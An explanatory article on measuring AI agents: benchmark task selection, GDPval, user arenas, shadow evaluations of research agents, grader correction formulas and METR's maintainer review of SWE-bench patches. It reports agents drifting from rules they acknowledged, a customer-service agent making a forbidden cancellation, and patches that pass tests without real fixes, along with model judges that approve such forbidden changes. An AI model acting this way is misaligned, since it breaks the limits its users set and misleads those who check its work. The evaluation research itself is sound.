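Recent advice on agent benchmarks depends on how the result will be used. Someone choosing a product should test complete systems as sold. Someone comparing models should run each in several scaffolds, since Hardy and colleagues found that the scaffold is often the source of the uncertainty. For a general ranking, they recommend spreading the same number of tasks over many benchmarks, and project that using nine instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

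Benchmark maintainers can also save money by dropping tasks that every agent solves or that no agent solves, since these don't help rank the agents. Ndzomga proposes testing new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which cuts the number of tasks by 44–70% and largely preserves the ranking. The method failed on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, because only four tasks fell within that range. The selection also goes out of date as agents improve, so Ndzomga would still run the full benchmark at the start, periodically to check for drift, and after any major jump in ability.

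Using fewer tasks works better for ranking agents whose performance varies widely than for comparing agents that perform similarly. Many agent benchmarks are already small. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal, has 89 tasks. Its makers run each agent five times on every task, but Wang objects that their error bars reflect only the variation between runs, not the chance that another 89 tasks would have given a different result. He wants maintainers to publish results for each task, preferably from several attempts, so that anyone can make the paired comparison.

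Repeating a run is also a simple way to check how far to trust a small test. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, the same agent solved 11 of 15 tasks on the first run and 13 on the second, though nothing had changed. Current recommendations also include publishing the exact settings.

### A precise measure of the wrong thing

Critics reply that precision is worthless if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. That depends on whether the error affects all agents equally. A faulty grader that takes ten points off every agent leaves the differences between their scores unchanged. But if the grader favours one agent by ten points, adding more tasks only makes people more confident in the wrong result.

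Defenders answer that people can find and repair such errors in public. For example, the faulty scaffold behind the TAU-bench leak was in the benchmark's official repository, and once Kapoor's team had described the problem, other researchers could check whether it affected their work. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* was unaffected, because it used the retail tasks and the leaked examples came from the airline tasks. OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench likewise let other developers switch to a better set of tasks. Nobody can correct a maintainer's decisions in this way, because the reasons are often unrecorded and the maintainer can't judge the same patch afresh.

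This reply is strong when the fault is a bad test or a leaked answer, but weaker when the benchmark leaves out part of the job. SWE-bench contains only changes that maintainers accepted, so even perfect tests couldn't show whether an agent would recognise a request that the project should turn down.

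## The case for designs in between

Some researchers keep the realistic task and the human judge but drop the requirement that the work take effect. Several agents can then do the same task, and reviewers can compare the results without knowing which agent produced each one. In METR's study, for example, maintainers reviewed old patches.

The drawbacks are that the reviewers have less reason to look closely and that the agent usually gets only one attempt.

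### Expert comparisons in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to office work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. These occupations account for a large share of wages in their sectors and consist mostly of computer work. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, basing them on jobs like those they had done. Each task includes a request, the expert's own finished work and often reference files. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, shows one task, which is to make a one-page stage plot for a touring band, with an icon for every microphone and monitor and numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

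For the 220 tasks OpenAI has published, a different expert from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average. Each model did every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which gives nine comparisons per task. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beat or tied with the human expert's.

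In the original results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6%. OpenAI's later results put the best model at about 74%.

Two experts who graded the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. Averaging many comparisons reduces the effect of individual taste, but not of preferences that most graders share, such as a preference for attractive formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

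A win rate also differs from an approval rate. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to the human's, they rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about 26% unfit for use. In 23% of cases they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's work. The remaining work, roughly half, was usable but weaker than the human's, and a busy manager might well have accepted it.

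The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, comes closer to testing for human approval. Its evaluators compare an agent's work with a freelancer's and decide whether a client would pay for it. According to Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), the best agent in June 2026 succeeded on 4.17% of projects. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than the one that came close to parity with experts on GDPval. But the projects also differed from GDPval's tasks, and included video editing, architecture and game development, so it's unclear how much of the gap in results comes from the question the evaluators answered.

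GDPval also leaves out parts of office work that a live test would include. Its requests are complete, the model can't ask questions, and no task depends on proprietary software or talking to other people. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, removing hints such as where to find the data. GPT-5 then did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

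### Newer GDPval scores come from model judges

The most recent scores keep the tasks but replace the experts. Artificial Analysis runs models on the public tasks and turns blind pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of wins is:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting one DeepSeek model at 1600. Under the rating formula, Claude Opus 5.5 should beat that model in about 82% of comparisons.

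systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes the version that Artificial Analysis introduced in June 2026, in which three AI models take turns as judges. That version set human experts' work at about 1000 points, far below today's leaders. But such a rating shows that model judges prefer the newer models' work, which isn't the same as showing that experts do. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, after taking 24 turns per task instead of 45. Without human graders, it is hard to tell whether the quicker work was worse or the judges simply favoured more elaborate work.

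### Users compare two unnamed agents

An expert grader has to infer what the person behind a request wanted. In an arena, the person who sets the task also judges the result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, built one for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard:

1. The user chooses Windows or Ubuntu and sets up a virtual computer, either from one of more than 600 prepared starting points or with their own files and websites.
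2. The user writes a task, such as uploading a CV to a Slack channel.
3. Two agents, drawn at random, attempt it at the same time on identical machines.
4. The user watches both recordings, picks the better agent or declares a tie, and says whether each did the task correctly.
5. The site reveals the agents' names.

The researchers collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after removing duplicates, unsuitable requests and very weak agents. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first among 12 agents, although users judged it correct only 52.0% of the time. These were 2025 models, so the ranking itself is now mainly of historical interest.

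Correctness influenced users' choices most, but users also preferred agents that recovered from their own mistakes or asked useful questions. For example, OpenAI's Operator ranked above an agent called CoAct-1, even though users judged Operator correct less often (37.4% against 41.8%). However, CoAct-1 had only 110 votes. To check the labels, the researchers had three other people judge 100 of the recordings. Agreement was 0.72 for preference and 0.78 for correctness, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

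Wang and colleagues stress that their ranking differs from those of fixed benchmarks. Five of their agents also had scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of similar tasks. The best and worst of the five were the same in both rankings, but the middle three were in a different order, giving a rank correlation of 0.7. With only five agents, this is weak evidence that user rankings differ from benchmark rankings.

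The arena comes close to live work, but many of its users had no real need for the result. Of the 1,058 participants, 821 were paid workers the researchers had asked to submit a task. These workers were still well placed to judge whether the agent had done what they meant, but perhaps less likely to notice a fault that would matter only when someone used the result.

### Shadow evaluations

Research is harder to judge than a stage plot, and an agent can find the answers to published research questions online. In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on a question that people have answered in unpublished work, and those people judge its result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed this method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* as an alternative to submitting agents' papers to conferences. Conference decisions are partly random, and a developer can submit many papers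 and mention only the ones accepted.

The researchers, several of whom also ran the App Store experiment, worked with the people who wrote two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One paper is about whether a language model's "personas" can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other is about designing an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data make the model less accurate, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

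The authors wrote the questions for the agent without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and graded the papers. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw with $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for computing hardware, a virtual machine and full internet access. It could also get reviews of its drafts from a subagent and three AI reviewing tools. The researchers intervened three times, to work around a software bug, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

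Both authors rejected the agents' papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The authors found some minor results interesting, though, and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

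From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identify five ways in which the agents failed:

1. **Poor judgement about what a good paper needs.** They tested ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
2. **Uncreative responses to criticism.** When AI reviewers found basic flaws, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
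3. **Little real backtracking.** The TabPFN agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours. It then settled on arguing that the alarm was impossible and never changed course, with more than 100 hours left.
4. **Poor awareness of resources.** Both agents spent less than half of their model credits. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five.
5. **Instruction drift.** As the runs went on, the agents ignored rules they had acknowledged at the start. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

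The researchers repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, in case the first scaffold had caused the problems. This agent improved on the first by using real data that had changed over time, but it again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. It also managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

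Two failures, like the single success in the App Store, are too few to estimate how often such agents would succeed. By the same 5% standard, they rule out only success rates above about 78%. The logs are stronger evidence because they show different agents making similar mistakes, for reasons that more time or money probably wouldn't have fixed.

### Reviewers who know that an AI wrote the paper

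The reviewers were co-authors of the study and knew that an agent had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred their approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Each of these factors could have pushed the scores down.

Bias probably doesn't explain the whole result. The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, including the hand-picked data, and anyone can check the page counts. Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are also far below what acceptance requires. But the method will be less reliable when agents produce borderline papers, because even a small bias could then decide the outcome. The researchers have invited other experts to judge the papers, though they are withholding one until the human authors publish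 theirs.

They also plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which could make its results hard to interpret. The next published analysis, by Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) in *Transect*, examined a TabPFN run by an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The run used nearly 13 million tokens, 89% of them in subagents, and showed little sustained work on forming hypotheses. This fits the earlier findings but doesn't bring them up to date, because Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

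### Correcting an automatic score with a few reviews

Expert reviews are slow, so testers may want to combine a small number of them with an automatic grader that scores everything:

estimate = average automatic score + average of (reviewer's verdict − grader's verdict) on a random sample

Each verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The second term measures the average difference between the grader's verdicts and the reviewers'. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) uses a more general version, which reduces to this one when every task has the same chance of review and the grader's verdict serves as the prediction of the reviewer's.

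Suppose a grader passes 70% of an agent's results on 1,000 tasks. Reviewers and the grader both judge the agent's work on another 100 tasks drawn at random from the same source, and the reviewers' pass rate is 25 percentage points lower than the grader's. The corrected estimate of the agent's pass rate is 70 − 25 = 45%.

The uncertainty has two parts, one from each term:

standard error² = (variance of automatic scores / 1,000) + (variance of differences / 100)

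The variance of the automatic scores is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the reviewers rejected 25 results that the grader passed and agreed with it on the other 75, the reviewers' score minus the grader's is −1 in a quarter of cases and 0 in the rest, so the variance of this difference is 0.25 − 0.25² = 0.1875. The total is 0.21/1,000 + 0.1875/100 = 0.002085, and its square root is about 0.046, or 4.6 points.

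The 100 reviews alone would also have given an estimate of about 45%, with a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or 5.0 points. So the 1,000 automatic scores helped about as much as 19 more reviews would have. The gain depends on how often the grader and the reviewers disagree:

| Disagreements in 100 reviews | Corrected estimate | Standard error | Standard error from reviews alone | Reviews alone needed to match |
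| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 false approvals by the grader | 65% | 2.6 points | 4.8 points | 332 |
| 25 false approvals | 45% | 4.6 points | 5.0 points | 119 |
| 35 false approvals and 10 false rejections | 45% | 6.4 points | 5.0 points | 61 |

Testers using the grader in the last row would do better to ignore the automatic scores altogether. They can also avoid the loss as Ameur and colleagues do, by estimating from the reviewed cases how likely a reviewer is to accept a result given the grader's verdict, and using that probability instead of the verdict.

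The sample has to be random, because if testers review only the results that look suspicious, the average difference will be too large. Testers also shouldn't stop as soon as the interval looks decisive. In simulations where Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every case, the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of runs, but were wider. The correction brings the score into line with the reviewers' judgments, so it doesn't remove any errors the reviewers make.

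Each agent also needs its own sample. It is tempting to measure a grader's error rates once and use them for every agent. Suppose a grader approves 90% of good results and rejects 80% of bad ones. The usual correction is then:

true pass rate = (automatic pass rate + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1)

Suppose a second agent succeeds on 60% of tasks but works in roundabout ways, and the grader passes only half of its successes and 20% of its failures. The grader will pass 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38% of its results. The formula turns this into 26%, which is further from the true 60% than the raw score.

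Real judges can vary this much. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three model judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18–48% among the longest. In their own partly simulated test with four agents, using fixed error rates made one agent's score wrong by 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Reviewing a random sample for each agent kept the average error below 0.3 points.

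### Can a model judge replace the reviewers?

A model judge is a language model that scores an agent's work in place of a person. It can read a whole conversation or report, which an ordinary test program can't, and it is much cheaper than an expert. On GDPval, the automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. But Patwardhan and colleagues report that the grader received a rubric for each task as well as the files, and they still recommend human graders.

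*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested judges without such help on tau2-bench, a benchmark where agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. In one case, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The benchmark's own grader fails the agent because the final database doesn't match a stored answer, but the model judge, which reads the conversation, passes the agent.

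The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of 2,160 conversations, but agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2%. It passed 92.3% of the conversations that the grader failed. Im and a colleague then labelled 120 conversations without seeing any of the automatic verdicts. After weighting, the judge agreed with them 58.4% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly. Always answering "yes" would have matched their labels 56.8% of the time, and the stored answers matched them 81.8% of the time.

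This judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, so I also tried stronger ones. The table shows how they did on 11 conversations in which the agent made a forbidden change and 55 in which it did everything right. The simple rule uses no model and checks only whether the agent changed the database when the task called for it.

| Judge, with the full conversation | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
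| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the company's policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy made it much stricter but no better at telling good work from bad. The simple rule has an advantage because it relies on someone specifying in advance which tasks call for a change. It also misses changes that are expected but wrong, such as booking the wrong flight.

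Judges like these wouldn't help much with the correction formula either. For 100 human labels from this benchmark, the standard error is about 5.0 points. Adding 1,000 raw verdicts would raise it to about 5.3 if they came from the small judge and about 5.4 if they came from GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy. The stored answers would lower it to 4.5.

The human labels have limits too. The two annotators agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in only 65% of cases at first, and in 74% after they discussed the criteria. Replacing reviewers with a model is especially hard to justify on such questions, because it is unclear which verdicts the model should match.

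Model judges do better when someone has broken the task down into narrow criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of personalised phone tasks, the judge checked each run against a rubric and agreed with human annotators on 97% of 100 runs. With a judge that good and a pass rate near 50%, 100 human reviews combined with 1,000 automatic scores would estimate the pass rate about as precisely as 450 human reviews alone. *ParaAgent* (2026) reports agreement of 81–89% on broader qualities such as usefulness and faithfulness to sources. High agreement on one kind of task therefore doesn't show that a judge is reliable on another.

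### AI reviewers and the label on a paper

Replacing the authors in a shadow evaluation with AI reviewers wouldn't necessarily remove the bias against AI-written work. For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, another machine learning conference, and changed only the section where authors state how they used AI. The stated use ranged from none, to help with writing or code, to a research agent that planned and ran the experiments, to a paper written entirely by AI. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews. Because the rest of each paper stayed the same, any consistent difference in ratings came from the statement.

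All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it attributed the paper to a research agent, while help with writing or code made no significant difference. In a simulated conference with a single AI reviewer, a second review alone would have rejected some of the accepted papers. These significant penalties raised that share by 8 to 18 percentage points. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether such a statement changes a human reviewer's rating, so the size of this bias in the shadow evaluations is unknown.

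Testers can easily hide the label from a model, but disagreement between models is harder to deal with. When the papers stated that no AI was involved, Claude Haiku 5.5 rated 7% of them as a weak accept or better, while Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, did so for 99%. The models also disagreed about which papers were better, with pairwise rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.66, so adjusting for each model's strictness wouldn't be enough.

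The agents in the shadow evaluations had the same problem. One of their reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts while the others were much more critical, and both agents gave too much weight to the favourable reviews. The reviewer subagent never accepted a draft, but it rated most of them "weak reject", a milder verdict than the authors gave. Both papers were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether the subagent would have recognised a good one.

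## Whether passing a benchmark predicts human acceptance

Most people who read a SWE-bench score care about the hidden tests only as a way to predict whether a maintainer would accept the patch. The best evidence on how well the tests predict this is METR's study, in which maintainers reviewed patches for old SWE-bench issues. Unlike merge rates on GitHub, its result doesn't depend on which jobs people choose to give to agents.

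### METR's review of 296 patches

The researchers recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and agents' pass rates on those 95 were close to their rates on the full set.

The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them, including 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed and served only as a side check. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged.

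The maintainers reviewed patches on GitHub, with each project as it stood when the issue was open. For each patch, a maintainer accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason, and estimated how far it had progressed towards being mergeable. To make allowances for the agents, METR deleted debugging files they had left behind and told maintainers not to object if a patch lacked new tests.

The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. Reviewers seem to treat code differently when they know an AI wrote it. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), code reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For changes that tidy code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-generated version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. The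 question about AI always came second and also mentioned a human explanation, so the true effect of the label is probably smaller. METR's blinding was imperfect, because maintainers could guess a patch's origin from the style of the code and might have recognised a patch their own project had merged.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, so an agent's acceptance rate could not exceed its test score. This shortcut is fair only if the tests rarely fail good patches.

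### Adjusting for maintainers who reject merged work

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, although their projects had merged all of them. Reviewers disagree with each other, and a project's standards can change over the years. On average, the maintainers rated the patches as about 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that many of the objections were small.

METR treats 68% as the score of a perfect agent and divides by it:

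adjusted acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted rate is therefore 50%. Averaged over the five models, the test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

These gaps determine the average test score, *T*, and the average raw acceptance rate, *M*. The gaps give *T* − *M* = 34.9 and *T* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *M*/0.68 − *M* = 10.7, so *M* is about 23 and *T* about 58.

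| Patches written by | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Agents, average of five models | about 58% | about 23% | about 33% |

Among patches that passed the tests, maintainers accepted about 39% of the agents' (23 out of 58) and 68% of the humans'. Dividing 39% by 68% to adjust for the human acceptance rate gives 58%, so about 42% of the agents' passing patches would still not have been merged. METR rounds this to "roughly half".

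The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good work from agents and from people equally often, and that they never accept bad work. If they accepted 5% of the bad patches that passed the tests, the gap would grow by about two points, to 26.

A bigger problem is that the 68% comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and that uncertainty alone would put the gap anywhere between 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error doesn't account for this, or for having only four reviewers. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but one person reviewed all the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether the project or the reviewer was strict. Still, the test pass rate was well above the maintainers' acceptance rate in all three projects, so there is little doubt that a gap exists.

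### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

Maintainers could give three main reasons for requesting changes: the code was poor (wordy, or out of line with the project's conventions), the patch broke something else, or it didn't fix the problem. Although the rejected patches had passed the tests, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Even when METR counted every patch that the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to mergeable as a success, agents scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

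Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed and were rejected only for poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models.

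*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how an incorrect patch can pass a benchmark's tests. In one Django task, the code must give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses only a password that is already text, so 25 agent patches passed without converting it. Those patches would fail on a password stored as a number.

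To find more cases like this, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write extra tests for code that the existing tests never ran. They also had it write deliberately wrong patches that could pass the existing tests, and then tests to catch those patches. They checked all 500 tasks by hand and corrected the new tests on 53 of them, because those tests required details of the official fix. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these patches (about 20%) failed the stronger tests. Two authors examined 100 of the failures and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

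If METR's agents made such errors at a similar rate, stronger tests would catch around half of the passing patches that maintainers wouldn't merge. Maintainers would reject the rest for reasons that are hard to test, such as poor readability. The comparison is rough because the agents were different and no maintainers reviewed the 2,184 patches.

The number of false approvals researchers find also depends on how thoroughly they check. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to strengthen the tests, found 169 wrongly passed patches in SWE-bench Verified. Its tests rejected only 105 of Yu and colleagues' 11,041 patches. For *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, an expert judged 8 of 100 patches that passed the tests to be incomplete.

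### Weak evidence that the gap is growing

From the oldest to the newest models in METR's study, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, which would make benchmarks steadily more misleading if it continued. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. It also depends on which models and projects are included. Without GPT-5, which was never the top model on this benchmark, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the gap between test score and acceptance rate narrowed.

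People have interpreted the study's merge rates differently, and five models are too few to settle the disagreement. A forum post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, questions whether the rates show any upward trend. Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, is more optimistic. According to The Decoder, he argues that if AI capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold shortfall doesn't last long.

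### One attempt, and no automated checks

METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises after getting comments, as the person who fixed Django's username bug did. Many complaints about style would probably disappear after one round of feedback, or if the agent's instructions described the project's conventions.

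The maintainers also lacked the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, because these no longer worked on such old versions of the code. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, but they couldn't run those tests or see a style checker's warnings. In a real project, an agent could read the warnings and fix the faults before anyone looked at its patch. The lack of these checks and the limit of one attempt probably made the agents look worse than they would in practice, though ignoring missing tests and deleting stray files made them look better.

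METR also cautions that the issues were old, all the runs used one scaffold, and maintainers' standards may change as agents write more of the code.

### METR's smaller study of August 2025

In METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. It passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 issues and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

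Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, and none of the four was mergeable. A sample of four rules out only acceptance rates above about 53% (at the one-sided 5% level), so the result is compatible with the 39% in the later study. The reviewers were also stricter. None of the four patches included adequate tests, which was enough to fail them here, but maintainers in the later study were told to overlook this. Three of the four had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults.

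The tasks were also much larger, with human solutions changing more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample. The reviewers were not project maintainers, and they knew that an agent had written the code. The 2026 study is therefore the better source for the size of the gap.

Reviewers in the smaller study estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing patches mergeable. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks. The reviewers' estimates are rough and cover only four patches, but they suggest that a rejected patch can still save someone time.

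### What is known about newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of METR's review with models released in 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark built by Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and specified what a patch would need before they would merge it.

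A patch scores zero if it misses any requirement classed as a blocker. Otherwise, its score is weighted by how many of the other criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other programs check that the agent's own tests fail on the unrepaired code and that the patch doesn't change unrelated files. A model judge assesses readability and design.

One task is to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed where warnings go, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, but a test of the program's output would have missed it.

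In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Models therefore still often failed maintainers' criteria on difficult work. We can't tell from these scores whether METR's gap has narrowed, because they combine correctness with quality and the tasks are harder than SWE-bench's. There is also no equivalent of METR's 68%, and the maintainers wrote their criteria in advance rather than judging each patch, so nobody knows how often they would accept a patch that passes.

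Stronger models have come out since, and the benchmark has changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that scores a run zero if the agent looked up the solution online, and notes that Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

### Tests that reject correct work

The errors described so far make agents look better than they are, but hidden tests can also fail a good patch, as in the scikit-learn task that required a warning with exact wording. OpenAI looked for such tests in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, published on 23 February 2026. It selected the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one.

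They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that the issue didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never names this function, so a solution that uses another name fails before the tests check anything. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things nobody had asked for. For example, one pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the agent sees a description of only one. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

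The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that o3, a strong model, kept failing, where flawed tests are most likely. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. The true share of the 500 may be somewhat higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, but o3 solved those reliably, so their tests can't often reject correct work.

### One case in 27

METR's own check seems to contradict this. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They would accept a failing patch for only one of those issues, or 3.7%, which is far below even 16%.

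However, the two organisations counted different things. OpenAI counted problems with an unfair test. METR counted failures in which the patch was also good enough to merge, and most patches aren't. A rough calculation shows how far this goes towards explaining the difference:

1. METR's agents failed about 42% of tasks. If they failed every one of the 16% with flawed tests, those would make up 16/42, or about 39%, of the failures.
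2. Suppose that all the patches on these flawed tasks were as good as those that passed elsewhere. Maintainers would then accept about 39% of them.
3. The tests would have wrongly rejected 39% of 39%, or about 15%, of all failing patches. In 27 cases, that is about four.

Finding one when four are expected isn't very surprising, since one or none would turn up about 7% of the time. Four is also a high estimate, because some of the patches on flawed tasks were surely wrong. METR took the 27 issues from a pilot and a later check, not at random, and they came from three of the 12 projects. With so few cases, the 95% interval around 3.7% extends to about 19%.

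So OpenAI's audit doesn't overturn METR's main result. Even if the tests had wrongly rejected 15% of failing patches, the agents' adjusted acceptance rate would rise by about nine points, leaving a gap of about 15 points.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. A post published the next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from the benchmark and urged developers not to switch. In one task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the project had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave the same as "is one of". The tests were written before anyone noticed the bug, so an agent had to reproduce it to pass.

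OpenAI later audited the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation, in an announcement that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two separate ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The estimate of about 30% lies between these two results.

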